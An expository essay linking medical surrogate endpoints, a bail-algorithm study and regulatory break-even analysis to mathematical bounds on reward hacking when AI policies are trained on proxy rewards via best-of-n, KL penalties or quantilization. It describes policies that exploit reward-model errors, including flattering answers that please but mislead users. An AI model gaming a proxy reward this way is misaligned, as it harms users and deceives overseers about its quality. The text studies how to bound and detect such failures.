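A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers measure because the outcome they care about would take too long or cost too much to observe. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) give two US examples in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer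 withdrew the drug.

A drug can also improve the marker and harm the patient, even when a better marker is good for patients on average. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that Tambocor, a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats, led to more than 50,000 deaths. The paper also repeats a hypothetical example with two kinds of patient, in which the drug affects survival only by changing the heartbeat.

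| | Share of patients | Steady heartbeat without the drug | Steady heartbeat with the drug | Survival with a steady heartbeat | Survival without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable patients | 30% | 98% | 79% | 98% | 0% |
| Hardy patients | 70% | 2% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a steady heartbeat from 30.8% to 93.0%, but survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. Almost all of the improvement in heartbeat goes to hardy patients, who would have lived anyway, while some vulnerable patients lose the steady heartbeat that was keeping them alive. A steady heartbeat raises survival by 30.1 percentage points on average, and multiplying this by the drug's effect on heartbeat (0.301 × 0.622) wrongly predicts that the drug would save about 19 patients in every 100. A randomised trial would put the same mix of patients in both groups and still show a large improvement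 in heartbeat.

An assistant could fail in the same way even if higher-scoring answers were better for every user. Suppose that most people want small talk, where a better answer matters little, and a few ask about drug doses, where it matters a great deal. Training that greatly improves the small talk and slightly worsens the answers about doses will raise the average score but lower the average benefit, because the reward leaves out how much is at stake in each conversation. A treatment can also do harm by a route that bypasses the marker, as when a drug for the heart damages the liver. The heartbeat example assumes that no such route exists, but a developer can't assume this about an assistant, because a flattering answer may both please and mislead the user.

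Yin and colleagues worked out when data can exclude the paradox, for yes-or-no markers and outcomes and a treatment that acts only through the marker. The marker's positive effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from the new trial's markers and an earlier study of untreated patients. One way to pass is for the effect to be larger than the share of treated patients with a bad marker plus the share of untreated patients with both a good marker and a good outcome. In the heartbeat example, these shares are 7.0% and 30.2%, so a steady heartbeat would have to raise survival by more than 37.2 points (a second condition sets a higher threshold here). It actually raises survival by 30.1 points, so someone with only these data could say that the drug lowers survival by at most 7.1 points, but not that it is safe.

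### How far could the marker drift from the outcome?

Hsiao and colleagues ask how different a new trial would have to be from an old one before a treatment that improves the marker does harm. In the old trial, Study A, researchers recorded both the marker and the outcome. In the new one, Study B, they recorded only the marker. The method has four steps:

1. Use Study A to estimate the average outcome at each value of the marker, separately for treated and untreated patients. This gives two curves.
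2. Add a random distortion to each curve, to represent ways in which Study B might differ.
3. Predict the outcomes in Study B from its markers and the distorted curves, and subtract the untreated average from the treated average.
4. Repeat the last two steps several hundred times.

The resilience probability is the share of simulated effects below zero. The name is misleading, since a high value means the paradox is likely. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects. Hsiao and colleagues use the 10th percentile, so 90% of the effects lie above the bound. The resilience set contains every setting of the distortions at which this bound is zero or higher. Of the three, the set comes closest to a break-even strength, because its edge marks how far Study B can depart from Study A before harm becomes a serious possibility.

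Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The marker was the 24-week change in patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in their blood. Study A had 830 patients with both measurements. For the 352 patients in Study B, the data included only the cell counts. They tried three families of distortion.

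| Shape of the distortions | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth random curves (a Gaussian process) | 1.4% | 0.41 |
| Polynomials | 3.6% | 0.31 |
| Waves (a Fourier series) | 14.4% | −0.18 |

The smooth curves and the polynomials suggest a low risk of harm, but with the waves the bound does not rule harm out. In all three cases the simulated effects are approximately normal, so the two figures in each row determine their average and spread. The averages are all close to 1, but the standard deviations are about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.84. The three analyses therefore give similar estimates of the most likely effect but allow for different amounts of error. With an average of 1, the bound reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 0.78.

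Study B contains no outcomes, so it can't show which spread is right. For the smooth curves, the spread depends on two settings: the variance of the distortions (σ²) and the distance along the marker's scale over which they persist (θ). The bound is positive when σ² = 1.25 and θ = 1, but negative when both are 5. Hsiao and colleagues fixed the settings themselves and acknowledge that there is no clear way to estimate both from a single earlier study. Several earlier studies would help, because their differences would show how much the curves tend to move.

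A developer could reproduce this arrangement by sampling the base policy's answers and recording each answer's score and what later happened to the user. These answers would serve as Study A, and the trained policy's answers, which have only scores, would serve as Study B. In the invented example of the quarrel between friends, follow-up would reveal each answer's later effect. The developer could then apply those effects to the answers that best-of-4 returns and calculate the fall of 1.09 directly. This would require no assumption about unmeasured factors, because best-of-4 only changes how often each answer appears.

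Other kinds of training are harder to handle. Study A included both treated and untreated patients, but labelled data from the base policy give only one of the two curves. The developer would have to take the other from an earlier trained policy, or use the base policy's curve for both and allow larger distortions. The trained policy may also get scores that the base policy almost never reached, and few or no labelled answers have such scores.

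The most serious difference is that reward training makes errors in one direction more likely. Hsiao and colleagues centre their distortions on the old curves, so the true curve is as likely to lie above the old one as below it. Reward training searches for answers with high scores, including some that score highly because the reward model overrates them. So at any given score, the trained policy's answers are more likely to be worse than the base policy's than better. A resilience probability that ignores this will tend to be too low.

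### An algorithm that predicts only one of a judge's concerns

A surrogate marker stands in for a single outcome, such as survival, but an AI system's true objective usually has several parts, and the reward includes only some of them. Economists named this problem omitted-payoff bias in a 2018 study of bail decisions. An algorithm can appear to beat human decision-makers because the comparison counts only the outcome the algorithm predicts, even though the humans were also pursuing other aims.

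After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The economists used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm predicted who would fail to appear in court if released, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They simulated a rule that jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk. If the rule jailed as many people as the judges did, it reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7%. It could also jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

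There were two reasons to doubt these figures. First, nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the data lack outcomes for the people judges thought most dangerous. The economists dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the records show what those defendants went on to do. Second, missed appearances may be the wrong thing to count, and random assignment couldn't settle that. Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed appearances, and they may also care about racial inequality in who goes to jail or about a defendant's children.

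The economists checked the considerations they had data on. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. The table compares what those people did after release with the average for everyone released.

| After release | Riskiest 1% | All released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court appearance | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Arrested for a new crime | 62.7% | 25.8% |
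| Arrested for murder, rape or robbery | 4.8% | 1.9% |

The people likely to miss court were also more likely to commit serious crimes, so a judge who cared mainly about violence had no reason to prefer releasing them. In the simulation, every category of crime fell along with missed appearances. The economists also tested limits on racial disparity, and when they required equal release rates for all races, missed appearances still fell by about 23%.

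These checks are persuasive about crime and race because the records covered both, but they give no information about a defendant's children. There, we can only ask how much the missing consideration would have to matter. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed court, or about 11.2 of every 100 defendants. A 24.7% reduction prevents about 2.8 of those missed appearances. Suppose the algorithm's rule also jailed five more parents of young children per 100 defendants (an invented figure). The rule would then do net harm if jailing a parent were more than 0.55 times as bad as a missed appearance, and many people would think it easily is. If the rule jailed only one more parent per 1,000 defendants, jailing a parent would have to be more than about 28 times as bad as a missed appearance for the rule to do net harm.

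The comparison between judges and the algorithm closely resembles training. A base policy has learned from text by people who cared about many things, including some that no reward model scores. When it gives a lower-scoring answer, it may lack skill, or it may have a habit that serves one of those other aims, such as telling a user something unwelcome. A rise in reward doesn't show whether training improved the skill or removed the habit. The bail study therefore suggests testing the trained policy on every other consideration for which data exist before making assumptions about the rest.

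### Break-even analysis in US regulation

Federal agencies in the United States must generally show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, but they regularly have to decide without being able to measure an important effect. Some benefits, such as dignity, have no market price. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once headed the White House office that reviews these rules, recommends break-even analysis for such cases. Agencies ask how high the unquantified benefits would have to be to justify the costs (Sunstein 2013, *Nonquantifiable*).

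Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, tells agencies to carry out such an analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. An agency can ask how small an unmeasured benefit could be, or how large an unmeasured cost would have to be, before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. The question about costs applies to a trained policy with a measured gain and a possible unmeasured loss.

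The circular is again in force in its 2003 form. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew the changes almost immediately on taking office, according to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Agencies still have to produce an analysis, but in October 2025 the White House shortened its own reviews of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, which leaves less time to examine it. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) quotes two tax specialists who object that the required analysis gives little useful guidance for many rules in their field.

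A 2010 Justice Department rule on access for disabled people shows how the method works. The rule required more space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that people could move from a wheelchair more safely and without help. For rooms with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the benefits the department could express in dollars by $32.6 million a year. The department expected people with the relevant disabilities to use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the requirement would break even if they valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Rooms with inward-opening doors had a smaller shortfall of $19.1 million a year, but the department expected only 8.7 million visits, so the break-even value was about $2.20.

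The calculation divides a measured loss by the amount of an unmeasured good, so it has the same form as the break-even weight with the signs reversed. It also shows why the total shortfall is a poor guide. The outward-opening doors had the larger shortfall, but their threshold was by far the easier to meet because so many more people would benefit.

Critics object that the method leaves out the hard part, which is showing that the benefit reaches the threshold. After an agency calculates a threshold of $2.20, an official who favours the rule can simply declare that the benefit is worth that much. Some legal scholars add that an "unquantifiable" benefit is often one that nobody has yet tried to quantify, and that a real estimate would be more informative than a threshold. Sunstein concedes in his later essay *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that break-even analysis falls short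 of a full comparison of costs and benefits, but he defends it as a way to test whether a measure would improve welfare when important figures are missing. He argues in *Nonquantifiable* that it is most useful when the agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing value.

The toilet room example supports that reply. Hardly anyone would value avoiding a humiliating or dangerous moment at less than 5 cents, so a very rough lower bound is enough to decide the case of outward-opening doors. People could reasonably disagree about whether it is worth $2.20, and the department would need better evidence there.

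The department could estimate how many visits the rule would affect, so only the value of each visit was unknown. Developers usually lack a comparable estimate, and one who has never measured an omitted component knows neither its weight nor how far training has moved it. But the developer does know how much the policy has changed, which limits how far the average of anything the policy affects can have moved.

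## How much of the true objective must be missing to cancel the measured gain?

To find how far training can have moved an unmeasured quantity, let L be an answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy. In the invented example of the quarrel between friends, best-of-4 multiplies the probability of the flattering answer by 2.41, the candid one by 0.56 and the curt one by 0.04. Under the base policy, L has a mean of 1, because the trained policy's probabilities add up to 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is 1.04 in this example.

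Multiplying by L replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, so the average of any quantity M under the trained policy equals the average of L × M under the base policy. The change in M is therefore

ΔM = base-policy average of (L − 1) × M

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|ΔM| ≤ standard deviation of M × √χ²

The answers' later effects have a standard deviation of 1.25 under the base policy, so best-of-4 could have changed their average by at most 1.27. It lowered the average by 1.09. A developer can calculate χ² from the two policies alone, and only has to assume how much M varies. The developer can also use the scores to tighten the limit.

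### A proxy that tracks the truth on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the true objective over some familiar range of behaviour. Someone who programs self-driving cars to ease congestion might reward average speed, since among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper turns this into a definition. A proxy R is r-correlated with the true objective V if, over the base policy's behaviour,

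r = average of [(R − mean of R) ÷ SD of R] × [(V − mean of V) ÷ SD of V]

and r is above zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The definition leaves R and V free to disagree completely about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less of the true objective than the base policy did. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would have taken for a proxy, such as the true objective with its sign reversed. A mediocre result doesn't count as hacking unless it is worse than the base policy's. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which almost every incomplete reward is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the less strict definition partly because it covers only rewards that are reasonable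 to optimise.

For a chatbot, the behaviour in question is an answer to a prompt. For an agent that takes many steps, it is every situation the agent meets and every action it takes there, weighted by how often they occur. A small change in what an agent does at one step can lead it into very different situations later. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on step-by-step differences in action probabilities fails to guarantee a true gain. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing action probabilities gives the same result as comparing how often situations and actions occur.

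Write G for the true gain in standard deviations of V, and z, as before, for the measured gain in standard deviations of R. The paper's main theorem states that

G ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (z − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

provided that overlap holds, meaning that the base policy sometimes does whatever the trained policy does. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz limit to a single quantity, R − rV, with R and V both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. This quantity has a variance of 1 − r², and training changes its average by z − rG. So z − rG is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

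Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy does not guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor 1 ÷ r in the lower bound. Since z can't exceed √χ², the bound is at most 0.63 × √χ² when r is 0.9 and at most 0.27 × √χ² when r is 0.5, and this maximum shrinks towards zero as r does.

### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every objective that has correlation r with the proxy and look for the one that the trained policy serves worst. Their answer is

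G ≥ r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

They derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same result in four steps. We rescale R and V to each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.

1. Split the true objective into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder: V = rR + √(1 − r²) × U. The remainder U has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with R.
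2. Split the change in policy the same way: L − 1 = zR + Q. The coefficient is z because the average of (L − 1) × R is the measured gain. The variance of L is χ², and zR accounts for z² of it, so the variance of Q is χ² − z².
3. The true gain is the average of (L − 1) × V. Multiplying out gives four terms. The product of zR and rR averages rz, and the two terms that pair R with U or Q average zero. This leaves G = rz + √(1 − r²) × (average of Q × U).
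4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of Q × U is no lower than −√(χ² − z²). Substituting this value gives the bound.

Liu and colleagues prove that one objective reaches this minimum, so no higher lower bound is possible from r, z and χ² alone. The earlier theorem's bound is lower, except where both bounds equal zero. For best-of-4 with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the exact worst case is a gain of 0.72, while the earlier theorem guarantees only 0.59. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures are −0.26 and −0.41.

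Chernozhukov and colleagues' bound for omitted variables also depends on the product of two strengths, and researchers have to assume both. In reward training, the developer can calculate how far the policy has changed in directions the score doesn't explain, √(χ² − z²), and has to assume only r.

### The break-even share

A loss becomes possible where the lower bound crosses zero. The algebra that follows is not from either paper. Setting the exact bound to zero and squaring gives

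r² × z² = (1 − r²) × (χ² − z²)

Once the right-hand side is multiplied out, r² × z² cancels, leaving r² × χ² = χ² − z². Therefore

1 − r² = z² ÷ χ²

The left-hand side is the omitted share, which is the fraction of the true objective's variance across the base policy's answers that a linear function of the proxy does not explain. The true objective must have risen if the omitted share is below z² ÷ χ², but may have fallen if it is above. The bound in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem reaches zero at the same break-even share. This break-even share is the counterpart of the robustness value in regression.

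The right-hand side, z² ÷ χ², is the share of the change in policy that a straight line in the score explains, because the correlation between an answer's score and its probability ratio L under the base policy is z ÷ √χ². If L rose in exact proportion to the score, this share would be 100%, and every objective with a positive correlation to the proxy would have improved. A smaller omission is enough to undo the gain when the line explains less of the change.

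One can also express the threshold as the size of a particular component. Suppose that V = R + M, where M is uncorrelated with R under the base policy, and let k be M's standard deviation divided by R's. The omitted share is then k² ÷ (1 + k²), and the break-even value is

k = z ÷ √(χ² − z²)

Any weight that M should have is already included in k. If M tends to fall as the score rises, even among the base policy's answers, a smaller component is enough to cancel the gain. By the limit on ΔM above, the smallest component that could do so has a relative standard deviation of z ÷ √χ².

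The quarrel example can be used to check the formula. Best-of-4 has a z of 0.97 and a χ² of 1.04, so the formula gives a break-even share of 90.5% without using the answers' later effects. The break-even weight calculated from those effects was 0.73. An objective that adds 0.73 times the later effect to the score has a correlation of 0.31 with the score, and 1 − 0.31² is also 90.5%. The match is exact because, with three answers, only one pattern is uncorrelated with the score: the candid answer against the other two. The omitted component therefore had to be the worst case or its opposite. With thousands of possible answers, there are many other patterns, and most would do less harm.

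### How the share falls as selection gets stronger

For best-of-n, χ² has a formula. Rank the base policy's answers to a prompt from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and assume no ties. An answer with rank u becomes n × u^(n−1) times as probable, since it wins only if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it. The average of the square of that ratio is n² ÷ (2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)² ÷ (2n − 1)

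*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this is an upper limit when answers can tie. In the quarrel example, the limit is 1.29 and the actual value is 1.04. A developer who uses the limit will understate the break-even share, which is a cautious error.

If scores follow a normal distribution, z is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table combines these values of z with the formula for χ².

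| Answers drawn (n) | Measured gain (z) | χ² | Break-even share | Correlation (r) at break-even | Break-even SD of an uncorrelated component, relative to the proxy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 95% | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 82% | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 43% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | 13% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | 2.1% | 0.99 | 0.15 |

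With two draws, the bound rules out a loss for almost any reward that correlates positively with what people care about. With 1,000 draws, it rules out a loss only if the reward captures at least about 98% of the variance in what they care about.

The share falls because χ² grows roughly in proportion to n, while z grows ever more slowly. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 0.73 to the measured gain but multiplies χ² by ten. The extra draws shift probability towards answers that the base policy gives once in several hundred attempts. These answers are too rare to affect the correlation between proxy and truth much, so a high correlation over ordinary answers is weak evidence that the proxy is accurate for them.

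Training changes a chatbot's answers but not its prompts, so a developer applying these formulas to a chatbot should subtract the prompt's average score from each answer's score. Otherwise, differences between easy and hard prompts inflate the proxy's standard deviation and make z look too small.

If the omitted share exceeds the break-even share, the true objective is no longer guaranteed to improve, but it still may. Suppose the proxy in the best-of-16 case captures half of the variance in the true objective. The omitted share is then 50%, a little above the break-even 43%, and the true change could be anything from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations to a gain of 2.69. This range doesn't make a loss likely, and the break-even share is not a probability. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true objective, yet no policy has a lower bound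 above zero.

The share measures how much a component varies among the base policy's answers, not how much it matters morally. A grave harm that the base policy almost never causes adds little to that variance, so it can fall within a small omitted share.

### What the most damaging component looks like

The component that reaches the bound is Q from the proof with its sign reversed. It is lowest where training has raised an answer's probability furthest above what a straight line in the score would predict. The table shows this component for best-of-16 with normally distributed scores, scaled to just cancel the measured gain. Scores, component and true value are all in standard deviations of the proxy.

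| Score | Times as probable as before | Omitted component | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | almost 0 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 11.3 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 15.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Up to a score of about 1, higher-scoring answers are better, by more than their scores indicate. Answers that score 2 are worse than average. Only 2.3% of the base policy's answers score above 2, but best-of-16 returns one of them 31% of the time. A reward for warmth could behave like this if warmth helps people until it becomes flattery.

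*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a more extreme arrangement in one of its proofs. It sets up the two rewards so that best-of-n returns the drawn answer with the lowest true reward whenever one particular answer is not drawn.

A missing component that does a simpler kind of harm must have a larger standard deviation than the worst-case component to cancel the gain. Suppose that the top-scoring 0.1% of answers all do the same amount of damage and the rest do none. Best-of-100 returns a damaging answer 9.5% of the time, so to cancel its gain of 2.51, each damaging answer would have to do harm worth about 27 standard deviations of the proxy. This component would have a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the worst case. It would still vary less overall than the proxy score, even though its effect on single answers would be disastrous.

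At the other extreme, best-of-n doesn't change the distribution of a component that is independent of the score. Selection depends only on scores, so it doesn't change the mix among answers with equal scores. If British and American spellings are equally common at every score, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will still yield each equally often, however much spelling matters.

Being uncorrelated with the score is a much weaker condition, because it rules out only a linear relationship. The component in the table is uncorrelated with the score even though the score completely determines it.

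The same reasoning applies to the ideal policy under training with a KL penalty. As Mroueh explains, this policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/τ), where τ is the penalty strength, and then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Two answers to the same prompt with equal scores therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

For such policies, the component can affect the gain only through how its average changes from one score to the next, so its variation among answers with the same score is harmless. If the score accounts for only a tenth of an uncorrelated component's variance, the component has to be √10, or about 3.2, times as strong as the earlier table states to cancel the gain. For best-of-16, its standard deviation would have to be 2.7 times the proxy's instead of 0.87 times. Real training only approximates the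 ideal policy and may also shift features unrelated to the score. The general bound still covers these side effects as long as the developer calculates χ² from the probabilities of whole answers rather than from the scores alone.

### What a KL divergence reveals

Developers who penalise the KL divergence usually know its value, and may never have calculated χ². Both describe the same ratio. Under the trained policy, the KL divergence is the average of log L, and χ² is the average of L, minus 1. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. This means that the KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), or

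χ² ≥ e^KL − 1

Sason (2015) derives this inequality in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences*, and *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) proves it by the same argument. The break-even share is therefore at most z² ÷ (e^KL − 1).

At 10 nats, e^KL − 1 is about 22,000. With a measured gain of 3, the share is at most 9 ÷ 22,000, or about 0.04%. Ruling out a loss would require a correlation of at least 0.9998 between the proxy and the true objective. In the worst case, an uncorrelated component with a standard deviation 2% of the proxy's could cancel the gain. The gain may still be real, but after so large a change in policy, agreement between the proxy and the true objective on the base policy's answers isn't enough to establish that. The developer needs evidence about the trained policy's own answers.

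A larger measured gain would not help much, because the KL divergence limits z as well. Mroueh proves that, for normally distributed scores, z can't exceed √(2 × KL) however the developer optimises. Combining the two inequalities gives a ceiling that depends on the KL divergence alone:

break-even share ≤ 2 × KL ÷ (e^KL − 1)

The ceiling is 63% at 2 nats, 31% at 3, 7% at 5 and 0.09% at 10.

A small KL divergence therefore can't show that the guarantee is strong, although a large one can show that it is weak. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, with all other answers in their old proportions. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* points out that no general inequality bounds χ² in terms of KL divergence. Laidlaw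 and colleagues recommend penalising χ² for this reason. A KL penalty rises only with the logarithm of L, so it penalises answers that used to be extremely rare only lightly.

The difference matters even when scores are normally distributed. The ideal KL-penalised policy then shifts the whole distribution of scores up by z without changing its shape, and its χ² is e^(z²) − 1. If the penalty is set so that this policy has the same measured gain as best-of-16 (1.77), its KL divergence is lower (1.56 nats against 1.84), but its χ² is 21.6 instead of 7.26, so its break-even share is 14% instead of 43%. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as probable, whereas the KL-penalised policy has no such limit. If training introduces an answer that the base policy never gave, L and χ² are infinite, and, as Liu and colleagues note, the correlation doesn't limit how bad that answer could be.

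## When do these bounds fail, and what other limits on the harm exist?

The chi-squared bound depends on how closely the proxy tracks the true objective and how much the omitted component varies, both calculated over the base policy's answers. Neither quantity reflects the value of an answer the base policy never gives. Suppose a proxy matches the true objective exactly on everything the base policy does, so their correlation is 1 and the omitted share is zero. If training then introduces a new kind of answer, that answer could be worth −10 or −10 million without changing either figure.

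### Answers too rare to notice

A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so overlap rarely fails completely, but it often fails in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for text that a reward model would score highly. The chat model Llama 2 would produce the highest-scoring text they found about once in 10^582 attempts, so no realistic sample of its answers would contain it.

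Bad answers can be much less rare than that and still mislead a developer. Suppose that scores equal true values for ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and that one answer in a million has a score of 5 and a true value of −100. The correlation between scores and true values is still about 0.99, and a sample of 100,000 answers would most likely contain no bad ones. A trained policy that gave the bad answer half the time would lower the average true value by about 50. A developer would get no warning of this from the correlation, but would get one from the policy's chi-squared divergence, which would be about 250,000.

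Estimates of the divergence can also be wrong. For agents that act over many steps, Liu and colleagues train a second network to estimate how much more often the trained policy reaches each situation than the base policy does. They found that policies trained with an earlier chi-squared penalty still reached situations that the base policy never had, partly because this network had too little training. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. In two of their simulators, the network detected no unseen situations, but they acknowledge that it may have missed them.

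A developer can also collect labels on the outputs that training is likely to favour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculate how many labels this saves in a simple model with one good output and K bad ones. An automated judge wrongly prefers the bad outputs, and each expert label corrects the judge on that output only. If K = 100 and the base policy gives a bad output once in 1,000 attempts, their theorem implies that even 71,000 labels on the base policy's outputs would not be enough, because about half of the bad outputs would never be labelled. Strong optimisation would then make the trained policy produce almost only those unlabelled bad outputs.

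About 1,500 labels would be enough, with 95% probability, if the developer drew the outputs from what Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope. This distribution gives extra weight to anything a policy trained on a slightly different reward might do. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's, and they concede that a developer typically can't verify this. A judge that learned from one bad output to recognise similar ones would need fewer labels in either case.

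### A cap on how much likelier anything becomes

Another limit doesn't depend on correlation. Let H be a harm that is never negative, and let L again be the ratio of trained-policy to base-policy probabilities. The average harm after training equals the average of L × H under the base policy, so it can't exceed the largest value of L times the base policy's average harm. If training makes no output more than 100 times as likely, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it was before training.

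Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed the quantilizer around this fact, as the institute's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which makes each of those actions 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. If q is 0.01 and the base policy causes some disaster once in 100,000 actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

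Quantilization gives another kind of break-even figure. With normally distributed scores, a 0.01-quantilizer raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations and adds at most 99 disasters per 100,000 actions. To cancel the gain, each disaster would have to do harm equal to at least about 2,700 standard deviations of the proxy score. The developer has to assume how often the base policy causes the harm, but not how the harm relates to the score.

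Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap on L offers a better guarantee or achieves a higher score than the quantilizer. Best-of-100 has the same cap, since it can make an answer at most 100 times as probable, but its measured gain is only 2.51. However, best-of-100 does better by the chi-squared bound, with a break-even share of 13%, compared with 7% for the quantilizer, whose χ² is 99. Which method is safer therefore depends on what the developer is willing to assume about the omission.

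The cap has three weaknesses:

- **The base policy may already be dangerous.** If it causes the harm once in 100 actions, a hundredfold cap rules out nothing.
- **The cap compounds.** An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 1%, can make a particular sequence 10^20 times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.
- **Benefits can hide harms.** The forum essay *when to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee disappears if the omitted term can be positive as well as negative, with no limit in either direction. A base policy that does great good as often as great harm has an average near zero, and a quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. The developer needs an estimate of the harm alone, before subtracting any benefits.

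The marginal sensitivity model used in medical studies places a similar cap on the odds of treatment.

### How much a KL divergence can limit

Most developers track the KL divergence, which also limits how far an omitted component can move if extreme values are rare enough. The argument takes four steps:

1. Measure M from its base-policy average, and choose any positive number t. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the trained policy's average of tM − log L is at most the logarithm of its average of e^(tM) ÷ L.
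2. Dividing by L turns an average under the trained policy into one under the base policy. The average of log L is the KL divergence. Therefore t × ΔM ≤ KL + log(base-policy average of e^(tM)).
3. If M is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the last term is t²σ² ÷ 2. A component is called sub-Gaussian if the term is never larger than this for some σ.
4. Dividing by t gives ΔM ≤ KL ÷ t + tσ² ÷ 2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 × KL) ÷ σ, which gives

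|ΔM| ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

Applying the same steps to −M gives the limit in the other direction. Mroueh proves this limit for rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, and it also holds for a component the reward omits.

The next table applies all three measures of policy change to best-of-n. The middle columns give the limit on a normally distributed component, in units of that component's standard deviation. The last two columns give the highest possible frequency of a harm that occurs in one of every 100,000 base-policy answers. Each entry uses only the measure named in its row.

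| Measure | Normal component, best of 16 | Normal component, best of 100 | Rare harm, best of 16 | Rare harm, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.92 | 2.69 | 20% | 37% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2.69 | 7.02 | 0.85% | 2.2% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.97 | 2.67 | 0.016% | 0.10% |

For a normally distributed component, the KL divergence gives about as tight a bound as the largest ratio and a much tighter one than chi-squared. For a rare harm, the KL bound is nearly useless, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of L. Best-of-16 can't make any harm more than 16 times as likely, but a developer who knew only its KL divergence couldn't rule out a harm rising from 0.001% of answers to 20%.

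The three measures correspond to Rényi divergences of different orders. The KL divergence has order 1, log(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has risen the most. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to study reward hacking. For best-of-n, the largest ratio gives a tighter limit than chi-squared on any harm that the base policy causes in fewer than one in 2n answers.

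### When extreme harms are not rare enough

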